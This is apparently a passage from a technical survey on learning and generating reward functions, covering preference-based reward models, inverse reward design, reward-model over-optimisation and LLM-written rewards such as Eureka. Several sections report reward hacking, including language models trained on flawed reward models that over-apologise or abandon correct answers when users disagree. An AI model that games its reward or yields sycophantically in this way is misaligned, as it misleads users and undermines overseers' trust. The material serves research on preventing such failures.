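$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where o is what the agent observes and a is its action. Suppose the estimated rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

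$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.73$$

Total rewards of 102 and 101 give the same answer as totals of 2 and 1, because only the difference counts. Comparisons can't determine the overall level of the reward, so Christiano and colleagues shifted it to average zero.

A neural network computes r̂, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. The penalty is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the person picks the first clip. It is 1.31 if they pick the second, and training then brings the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and, more importantly, keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, so a careless click on a pair with an obvious answer can't distort the reward too much.

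Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and trains on the estimated reward. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The reward networks, usually three, train on all the answers so far. The system tends to pick pairs on which the networks' predictions differ, though in some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought agents close to the performance of agents trained on the real reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered automatically from the real reward, agents did slightly better than those trained directly on it. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, since it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. Similarly, in the racing game Enduro, human labellers favoured any progress towards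 passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices beat one trained on the game's score.

The other Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, agents learned a good deal in most of the seven, but the Qbert agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, with feedback from the researchers, who presumably knew what would help. Each robotics result with human feedback comes from a single run.

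People answered each question in about three to five seconds, so no task needed more than about five hours of their time. At the American minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment.

### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design applies the same kind of inference to a reward function a designer has already written. In the main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later encounters lava, which the reward function doesn't penalise, and drives into it.

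Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that work well where she tests them. In symbols,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

where w̃ is the set of weights Alice wrote, w\* is the set she would have written if she had thought of everything, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ holds the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ there, such as steps on grass. A large β means that Alice rarely writes a reward that works badly in training.

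Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a probability for each possible w\*, given w̃. The calculation has to consider how well every other reward Alice might have written would have worked, and evaluating each one requires planning a route. One shortcut treats her reward as a set of demonstrations. The robot works out how it would behave under w̃ in training, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if it had watched an expert behave that way β times.

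No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero and the true weight on lava doesn't affect the formula. Alice's reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start, but fairly confident about dirt and grass.

Suppose the direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour takes ten. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. A robot that takes its reward function literally gives lava a weight of 0, gets −0.4 for the direct route and −1 for the detour, and crosses the lava. Now suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. The average is still 0, so a robot that maximises its expected reward also crosses. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the robot plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of plausible weights and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward.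 The worst case is −20.4 for the direct route and −1 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

They tested this in Lavaland, a grid world where lava covered 5% of the test map and none of the training map. The cautious robot touched lava in far fewer runs than the literal one. In one variation, two sensors agreed during training, but in the test, one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for grass, and the other's resembled those for the target. The literal robot headed for the lava when it was closer than the target, while the cautious robot went to the target, where both sensors' readings agreed.

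In the most realistic variation, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava if Alice's reward was a simple function of those numbers. If she had first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, both robots did worse, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels and sometimes labeled it as the target.

The rewards in these experiments were random or fixed in advance, not written by human designers, so the results don't show whether real engineers make the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer instead.

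### What happens when training exploits the errors

A learned reward is itself a proxy, and agents can exploit it as they do hand-written ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, points out that predicting the original comparisons well offers limited protection, because training pushes the agent towards answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model trained with it apologised more and more, until training collapsed.

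Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how such failures develop. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models to predict those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

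They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which tells how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. With d as its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The left formula is for generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest, and the right one is for reinforcement learning. The constants α and β depend on the proxy (this β is unrelated to Alice's). In the left formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

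The fall in the gold score means that the proxy's errors have some pattern other than simple noise, such as being worse for unusual answers. If the errors were independent of quality, and both followed bell curves with the same spread, half of every apparent gain would be real, and further optimisation would still help.

Larger proxies and more comparisons helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies didn't over-optimise more, whereas bigger networks in Pan and colleagues' simulations often exploited flawed hand-written rewards more. However, Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and fits the formula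 for reinforcement learning to them.

How much training a given set of comparisons can support remained unclear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If K is small, more data doesn't help. If M is small, allowing more divergence only creates room for exploitation. Data also becomes a poor bargain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible gain by only about 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. But the judge was again a model, and people may be less consistent.

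### Three replies to over-optimisation

One response is regularisation, usually a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A designer can also train several reward models and average them, so that a mistake by one counts for less. This helps with mistakes that differ between the models, but not with the mistakes they share from being trained on the same comparisons.

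*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared both replies with its own method, in which a second network detects signs of exploitation inside the reward model and reduces the reward accordingly. One test measured how often a language model abandoned a correct answer because the user disagreed. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by 2026 standards.

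| Training | Gave in to the user | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Learned reward, no protection | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |
| With an average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 |
| With the auditing network | 36.4% | 78.6 |

The learned reward made the model far more helpful but also far more willing to give in. The two standard remedies removed at most about half of the damage, and both made the model somewhat less helpful. The auditing network did much better, although its inventors ran these tests themselves.

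The third reply is to keep collecting comparisons as behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons from the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies, presumably because the reward network had learned little about winning from the early clips. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead has the reward model adapt to the policy's internal states during training, so the policy can't keep exploiting one fixed pattern.

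*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the reward model and training the policy, with a large model simulating human answers. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

### What the person still designs

Inferring a reward from people's choices still requires someone to decide what to ask them. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and the wording mattered. For the four-legged Ant robot, they asked for clips in which it was "standing upright", and the human feedback worked much better than answers generated from the real reward. They used comparisons instead of scores because people gave them more consistently, and they made the clips long enough for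 people to understand what was happening. They also removed the penalty for large motor forces from the robotics tasks, since people can't see those forces in a video. A reward learned only from such comparisons therefore gives a robot little incentive to limit them.

People's preferences can also supply the fitness scores in a search over reward code. For language models, another model often grades the outputs instead of people, sometimes with a rubric.

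The inferred reward also depends on which features the method can use. Ziebart and colleagues' 22 counts don't cover scenery or potholes, so their method can't learn that drivers care about either. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up to the Lavaland work, also takes its features as given, whether hand-coded or learned by another method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what Alice wants. A neural network can build its own features, but only from information in its inputs.

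The model of human error is the easiest of these choices to overlook. Assuming that 10% of raters' choices are random protects against careless clicks, but if most raters favour apologetic answers, the algorithm will treat that as a preference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not account for systematic mistakes by the designer. Its β only sets how much the robot relies on Alice's reward for the terrain she tested, so the robot cannot learn anything about lava from her reward at any value of β.

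## How does a language model write and revise a reward function?

A language model, unlike the robot in Lavaland, starts with general knowledge from its training text, presumably including that robots shouldn't drive into lava. It can write that knowledge as code, so it needs no demonstrations or comparisons to draft a reward function. The draft still has to be tested, and the systems in this section differ mainly in how much the model may write and how they test the result.

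### Setting parameters or writing code

The most direct approach is to use the model itself as the reward function. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method by Kwon and colleagues in which a user states the desired behaviour in words, and a GPT model reads a description of what the agent did and returns a reward. This suits goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as fairness in a negotiation. But the model may have to run very often during training, and the agent's behaviour must first be converted into text. If the model writes a reward function instead, the function runs as ordinary code from then on.

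In Language to Rewards, a 2023 system, the model writes very little of that code. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the system's inventors argued that language models are bad at choosing a robot's low-level movements but can describe what the movements should achieve. The user types an instruction, and the model fills in a template that describes the motion. A second call to the model turns the description into code that sets the weights of reward terms people have already written. A controller then plans movements that score well and keeps replanning as the robot moves, so there is no policy to train. The user watches and types a correction for the next attempt.

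This restriction makes the system more stable and limits what can go wrong. The drawback is that people have to write the template and the reward terms, and the model can ask only for things that those terms cover. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, rebuilt Language to Rewards to compare it with their own system. One task was to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The available terms covered the height, speed and heading of its torso, and each term penalised the distance from a target value. The model chose a target speed of 3.6 metres per second, so a humanoid running at 5 would have earned less than one running at 3.6. The reward scored 0, on a scale where 0 means no better than training on the fitness measure alone and 1 means as good as the human-written reward. (Ma and colleagues trained a policy on this reward, so the result doesn't tell us how well the original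 controller would have done.)

Text2Reward, also from 2023, has the model write a complete dense reward in Python. Its prompt contains the instruction and a person's short summary of the environment, written as Python classes. If the code crashes, the model receives the error message and fixes the code, repeating this until it runs. One variant adds an expert's reward for a related task as an example. In another, a person watches videos of the trained policy and comments in plain language, and the model revises the code.

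When a language model writes the reward function as free-form code, it chooses which variables to use and how to combine them, which AutoRL left to people. It can also make many more kinds of mistake than a model that only sets weights, such as misinterpreting a variable or rewarding the wrong thing altogether.

### Eureka, step by step

Eureka combines free-form code with a search. In the original version the model was GPT-4.

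1. A script extracts the part of the environment's source code that defines the state variables, without any existing reward. The model receives this code, a short task description such as "To open the cabinet door", and some general advice about format.
2. The model writes 16 reward functions independently. Each function returns the total reward and, separately, the value of every term in it.
3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains one policy under each function that runs.
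4. The fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. Eureka turns that reward's training log into text, listing the value of every term and the fitness at regular intervals. Ma and colleagues call this "reward reflection".
6. The model receives the winning code and its log, and writes 16 new versions.

A run has five rounds, so it tries 80 candidates. Ma and colleagues did five separate runs for each task, training as many as 400 policies before the final evaluation. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

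Writing 16 functions at once protects against code that doesn't run. If half of all generated functions crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one function in the first batch worked.

In genetic programming, a low score doesn't show which part of the program is at fault. The log helps locate the fault, and Eureka's prompt includes instructions for reading the log. If a term hardly changes during training, the agent probably can't improve it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or remove it. If one term is much larger than the others, the model should scale it down. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole function.

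Later systems change step 4, for example by keeping a population or a tree of rewards instead of a single winner.

### A first draft for the cube

For the robot arm and its cube, a model might write this first draft (simplified, with heights in metres above the table):

```python
def compute_reward(gripper_pos, cube_pos, cube_height, target_height):
    reach = exp(-5 * distance(gripper_pos, cube_pos))
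    lift = cube_height / target_height
    hold = 1.0 if abs(cube_height - target_height) < 0.02 else 0.0
    total = reach + lift + hold
    return total, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift, "hold": hold}
```

Suppose the target height is 0.3 metres and the training log looks like this:

| Average per step | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| lift | 0.05 | 1.60 | 2.46 |
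| hold | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fitness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The fitness only shows that the arm never succeeds, but the terms show why. The lift term keeps growing past 1, so the arm must be raising the cube well above the target. At the target height a step pays 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. With the cube at 0.75 metres it pays 1 + 2.5 + 0 = 3.5, so the arm is right to keep going. A plausible revision changes two lines:

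```python
    lift = min(cube_height / target_height, 1.0)
    hold = 3 * exp(-20 * abs(cube_height - target_height))
```

Lifting the cube above the target height now adds no further reward. The hold term gives 3 at the target height and about 1.1 when the cube is five centimetres off, so the arm gets some guidance before it reaches the target. The total reward per step is 5 at the target and about 2 at 0.75 metres.

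Like the hand-written reward for this task, the revised function can still give more reward for letting the cube sag and lifting it again than for finishing. In the next log, all three terms would be close to their maximum while the fitness stayed at zero. Eureka's advice for that case is to rewrite the whole function, although adding a large enough bonus for finishing would be sufficient.

### What happens in real runs

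*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on a task where a robot arm has to press a button. This version used eight candidate rewards per round. All eight passed the code checks, and Eureka trained a policy with each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none, even though the same model wrote both rewards from the same prompt. Eureka kept the best reward, whose terms included reaching, pressing and centring, and gave the model their training statistics so that it could revise the reward.

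A designer who had asked for only one reward could have received the useless one, and running the code would not have revealed the problem. But luck in training also contributes to such a spread. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* separated the two causes by training agents on five generated rewards, using the same five random seeds for each. In DoorKey, a small grid game in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it accounted for about 7%. Both estimates are rough because each comes from 25 training runs, but they suggest that generating several rewards helps much more on some tasks than on others.

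Ma and colleagues print several of the model's revisions in full. In one, the humanoid's reward was the sum of the exponentials of its forward speed and its torso height. During training, the speed term grew from about 1 to 204, while the height term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. In its reply, the model described the height term as having little effect. The model then divided the speed by 5 and the height by 10 before taking the exponentials, and added a penalty for effort.

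For a humanoid running at 5 metres per second with its torso 1.2 metres up, this change cuts the speed term from 148 to 2.7 and the height term from 3.3 to 1.1. The height term is flatter than before, but it now counts for more relative to speed. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. Some of that gain may be luck, because each score belongs to the best candidate in its round and each candidate was used to train only one policy.

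Another revision worked for less obvious reasons. A simulated hand had to turn an object to a series of target orientations, and the first reward paid only for matching the target. The model added what it described as a penalty for spinning the object too fast. With ω as the speed of rotation, the penalty was

$$e^{-10(|\omega| - 5)} \quad \text{when } |\omega| > 5$$

and 0 otherwise. The exponent has the wrong sign for the stated purpose. The penalty is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at a speed of 6, so it discourages slightly fast spinning and ignores very fast spinning. The score still rose, from 9.29 consecutive successes to 10.43. A search that selects on fitness has no reason to reject a mistake like this, and a person who reads only the model's explanation won't notice it.

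### How well Eureka did in 2023

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came from the simulator Isaac Gym, and the other 20 involved a pair of robot hands doing things like stacking blocks or opening a bottle. The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with those the benchmarks' designers had written.

The headline result is that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, but this figure appears to include ties. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 hand tasks, which is 24 out of 29, or 83%.

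The average improvement was 52%, on the scale where the human reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, because a few tasks had extreme values. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Its main term was e^(20 × opening), which is 1 when the cabinet is shut and about 2,400 at the opening that counts as success. The other two terms could never exceed 1. According to Eureka's advice about oversized terms, the model should have shrunk the main term.

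The comparison gave the human rewards one advantage, since the training settings had been chosen to suit them. But Eureka could train hundreds of policies for each task and see their fitness, while the human rewards were used as published. The result shows that a search with GPT-4 can beat the rewards that come with a benchmark, but not whether it would beat an expert given the same 400 training runs.

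When the model received only the fitness values, without feedback on individual reward terms, the average score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%, with the largest drops on the more complex robots. Revising also helped, since two rounds of 16 candidates did better than 32 first drafts.

Eureka can also start from a human-written reward. In one task, two hands had to hold a kettle and a bucket and pour from the kettle into the bucket. The human reward penalised the distance between each hand and its handle, and added a bonus for bringing the spout to the bucket, but only when both hands were close to their handles. In the training log, the bonus stayed near zero. The human reward led to success in 11% of attempts, and the best reward after one round of revision led to success in 91%. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which variables matter but are less good at combining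 them. This fits what Booth and colleagues saw in the volunteers who set four numbers for Hungry–Thirsty.

The best-known demonstration was a simulated hand that spun a pen, which required two stages of training as well as a good reward. The model wrote the reward, and Ma and colleagues designed the stages. They first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations, then continued training with the same reward on a sequence of orientations they had chosen to make up a spin. A hand trained in only one stage couldn't complete a single spin.

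### Moving to a real robot

A reward that works in a simulator may produce a policy that fails on a real robot, where friction, weight and motor strength differ a little from the simulated values. Engineers usually address this with domain randomisation, which varies the physics during training so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. Someone has to choose how widely each physical value varies. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy isn't prepared for the real robot, and if they are too wide, the task may become too hard to learn.

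DrEureka, a 2024 extension of Eureka that its inventors used to get a four-legged robot walking, has the language model choose the ranges as well as write the reward. It works in three stages:

1. Eureka's search runs as before, except that the prompt also asks for stable, smooth motion. Fitness in a simulator gives no credit for being gentle on the motors.
2. The trained policy runs in simulators with different physics. For each physical property, such as friction, DrEureka records the range over which the policy still succeeds.
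3. The language model proposes several sets of ranges within those limits. A new policy trains under each set, and the researchers compare the policies on the real robot.

The second stage gives the language model information it couldn't get from the task description. Without it, the model may be able to estimate roughly how slippery a floor can be, but not how much slipping this particular policy can tolerate. The last stage replaces the simulated fitness score with the behaviour of the actual robot. Trials on a robot are slow, so DrEureka uses them only to choose between a few finished policies, after comparing the rewards in simulation.

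### How generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines what goes wrong when a model writes a reward in one attempt. Most of its tests use small grid games and Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It identifies two common failures and a rarer one.

The most damaging mistake is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One generated reward function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1 before discounting. The agent walked in circles and finished the game only about 5% of the time. The same mistake made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in loops in 1998.

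In the second kind of failure, the model misinterprets the environment's code. It might treat action 3 as opening a door when that action picks up an object, or use a variable that doesn't exist. In the third and rarest kind, the added rewards are too small to affect learning.

In the proposed repair, the agent trains for 500 practice episodes, and simple rules are then applied to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the language model is warned that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If both are below 0.1, it is warned that the added rewards may be too weak. The model then revises its code, up to three times, before the full training of 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs.

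| Task | No added reward | First draft | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

Repairing the reward function helped on all five tasks, by a wide margin on the first two. In FourRooms and LavaGap, however, the agent did best with no added reward, so the repair recovered only part of the performance lost with the first draft.

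Some of the large gains came from a standing list of common mistakes rather than from diagnosis. The prompt for repairs included this list, but the prompt for first drafts did not. When the model received only the numbers from the practice run, without the list or the warnings, the success rate was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding back just the list raised these rates to 87.6% and 70.7%. The gaps between these results and full repair were too small, given the variation between runs, to show that the specific warnings helped.

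In a stricter test, the prompt for the first draft included the same list and a complete description of the environment's code. With this fuller prompt, Haiku's first drafts reached 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, both about 21 points higher than before, and the errors about actions and variables disappeared. Repair then added much less. Across three models and the two tasks, the changes ranged from a loss of 5.6 points for Haiku on KeyCorridor to a gain of 15.7 points for the larger Claude Opus 5 on the same task. None of the six changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the model about likely mistakes before it starts seems to provide much of the improvement, and it adds only a paragraph to the prompt.

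Automatic diagnosis can also do harm. Hopper and HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) have no definition of success, so their success rate is always zero, while their average reward can be around 2,000. The diagnostic rule therefore flagged reward hacking in every round, and the model removed parts of the reward that were working. On HalfCheetah, the repaired rewards gave an average return of 2,040, compared with 2,190 for first drafts. Changing the rule stopped the false alarms but didn't make repaired rewards clearly better than first drafts.

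### What a person still supplies

Eureka describes its method as working without human intervention. This is true of the search, but someone first has to provide a simulator, a set of state variables, a task description and a fitness function.

The simulator takes a lot of work to build and a lot of computing to run. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary software usually comes with tests that are easy to repeat, while a program for a robot must be tested through a simulation, a training run or time on the robot. It reports that one run of Eurekaverse, a related system in which a language model writes training environments, costs about $15 in language model fees but occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours.

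A reward function can use only the state variables that the environment defines, and Eureka's prompt forbids the model to introduce other inputs. If a simulator doesn't report how hard the gripper is squeezing, for example, the model can't penalise squeezing. More information isn't always better, though. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* removed a field that described events in words, such as what the agent had just done, and success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, though with only five runs on each side. The generated code suggests this happened because the descriptions had encouraged the model to write overly specific rules.

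Task descriptions can be wrong. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' official descriptions where they could. In the description of DoorCloseInward, the task is to open a closed door, but the fitness function counts a success when the distance between the door handles is small, which presumably means that the doors are shut. A model that follows the description will write a reward for the opposite of what the fitness function measures. The search can recover if one of the 16 candidate rewards happens to result in closed doors, because candidates are selected by fitness, but a method that generates a single reward and never tests it has no way to correct the error.

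The final choice therefore depends on fitness, which can be written in one line for most of these tasks. A cabinet counts as open if it has moved more than 0.39 metres, and a balancing robot's score is the time until the ball falls. The humanoid's fitness is the distance it covers at each step, so two humanoids that run equally fast get the same score, even if one flails its arms and nearly falls at every stride. When Ma and colleagues had a person describe the faults in the humanoid's gait instead of using this score, most viewers preferred the result, although that humanoid ran a little slower.

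## Which parts of the automated search improve the result?

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round and starts the next round from it, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Researchers have since changed nearly every step of this loop, usually to search more widely or to get more out of each training run. Most of their papers report better policies than Eureka's, but a comparison from October 2026 suggests many of the changes make little difference.

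### Keeping more than one reward

The second-best reward may contain a good term that the best one lacks. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, argue that Eureka wastes such rewards and can settle too early on one design. Their system keeps a population of rewards divided into groups called islands. To produce a new reward, it picks an island, favouring those with higher average fitness, and asks GPT-4 either to change one term of an existing reward or to combine the best terms of two. It then trains a policy on the new reward and adds the reward to the island if its fitness is at least the island's average. Rewards occasionally move between islands, but the separation makes it harder for one early success to take over the whole population.

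Hazra and colleagues also object to Eureka's reliance on a fitness formula. They argue that for a task like driving, anyone who could write a good fitness formula could probably write the reward just as easily. REvolve instead shows people pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and asks which is better. The Elo system, which rates chess players by their head-to-head results, turns these choices into fitness scores. People also tick boxes for what went well or badly, and GPT-4 receives this feedback with the code.

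In a final test with new judges, REvolve's driving policy was rated 1575, compared with 1499 for a version of Eureka that also used human feedback and 1586 for a human driver. On the usual Elo scale, the 76-point gap between REvolve and Eureka means judges would prefer REvolve's driving about 61% of the time. For a running humanoid, the gap was 29 points, or about 54%. These results come from only two random seeds, because one generation of 16 policies took one to two days on 16 graphics processors.

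Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep the whole history of the search. Their system arranges the rewards in a tree, with each new reward branching off from the one it revises. To decide where to branch next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. At each fork, the system follows the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q - Q_{min}}{Q_{max} - Q_{min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N_{parent}+1)}{N_{child}}} + v\right)$$

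where Q reflects the fitness of the reward and its descendants, and N counts visits. The last term, v, comes from the language model's own estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy. It helps early in a hard task, when every policy may have a fitness near zero. The weight λ shrinks as the search goes on.

Suppose Q ranges from 0 to 0.8 and the search has visited a fork 10 times. Branch A has a Q of 0.6 after seven visits, and branch B has a Q of 0.4 after two. If we ignore v, a λ of 0.5 gives A a score of 1.16 and B a score of 1.27, so the search tries B, the less explored branch. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, A scores 0.83 and B scores 0.65, so the search returns to A, which has the higher Q.

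At the end of a branch, the system can prompt the language model to change the reward's structure or weights, or to reuse terms from successful rewards elsewhere in the tree. It can also prompt the model for a reward based on the whole sequence of revisions so far, or for one unlike those on other branches. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods across 17 simulated tasks.

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of the five best rewards found so far, so a bad round can't erase a good reward. It gives the language model three roles: inventing unfamiliar designs, cautiously repairing the best reward, and combining two good ones. The search favours invention in early rounds and shifts towards repair and combination later.

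On six Isaac Gym tasks, with the human-written reward scaled to 1, R²E averaged 2.49, compared with 2.15 for RF-Agent and 1.46 for Eureka. But these averages depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet, where the human-written reward did so badly that R²E's score was about eight times as high. Without that task, R²E still leads, but by much less, averaging 1.36 compared with 1.26 for RF-Agent and 1.13 for Eureka.

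### Getting more from each training run

In CARD, the language model writes one reward at a time, and an automatic check decides whether a revision is worth training on. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, base the check on recorded attempts from earlier rounds. Ideally, every successful attempt should earn more per step than every failed one:

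$$\min_{\text{successes}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;>\; \max_{\text{failures}} \frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

Here |τ| is the number of steps in the attempt. In practice, a reward passes if it gets a large enough share of the comparisons right. If it fails, the language model gets feedback on the reward's errors and writes a new one, without a training run.

The check uses the average reward per step because successful attempts often end early, which gives failed ones more time to collect reward. However, an agent maximises the total. Suppose an arm that lifts the cube properly earns 20 in 30 steps, while one that keeps letting it sag earns 30 in 60 steps. The proper lift has the higher average (0.67 against 0.5), so the reward function passes the check. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on it would still learn to let the cube sag, because that earns more in total.

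CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat Eureka on all 12 of their robot-arm tasks. However, a third round of revision made the results considerably worse on two tasks.

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) screens rewards in stages for a robot that moves through crowds. The first stage checks, without any training, whether a reward ranks recorded journeys sensibly, with success first, then progress, then collision. The second stage trains small policies for 8,000 steps each, and the third trains full policies for ten million steps.

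The final robot reached its goal in 93.2% of trials, compared with 91.4% for CARD, 86.7% for Eureka and 89.4% for an existing hand-designed reward. The first two stages alone reached 92.9%, so most of the gain over the hand-designed reward came before the resource-intensive third stage. However, the robot also spent more of its time in places where people were about to walk than it did with the hand-designed reward.

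R\* changes how the search sets a reward's numbers. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes it, the language model writes small programs that pick the better of two stretches of behaviour. R\* then refits the reward's numbers to those choices using the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices. Suppose one stretch has a total of 5 for reaching and 2 for holding, and another has 8 and 0. With equal weights of 1, the second scores higher, 8 to 7. If the program picks the first, raising the weight on holding to 3 increases the first stretch's score to 11, so the reward also ranks it higher. R\* also creates a quarter of each batch without the language model, by inserting a term from one old reward into another.

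Most methods train every policy from scratch, even though the previous round may have produced one that can nearly do the task. ROSKA, the system in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution* (2024), starts each policy from a blend of the best previous policy and random values. It uses short trial runs to choose how much of the old policy to keep. This saves training, but it can make a new reward look good because of what the policy learned in earlier rounds.

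In LaRes, several agents learn at the same time, each with its own reward function, and share their experience. Sharing works because a reward function only assigns a number to what happened. If one agent knocks the cube over, the system can calculate what every other reward function would have given, so all the agents can learn from the event. LaRes tends to let the more promising agents gather the data. From time to time, the language model rewrites the weaker reward functions, using the best one as a guide.

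### Six methods under the same conditions

The papers behind these methods use different tasks, language models and learning algorithms, so it is hard to tell which changes matter. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* addresses this with BIRD, a framework that describes each method as a list of settings for one shared program. Methods that share a setting run the same code for it, so small programming differences are less likely to distort the comparison.

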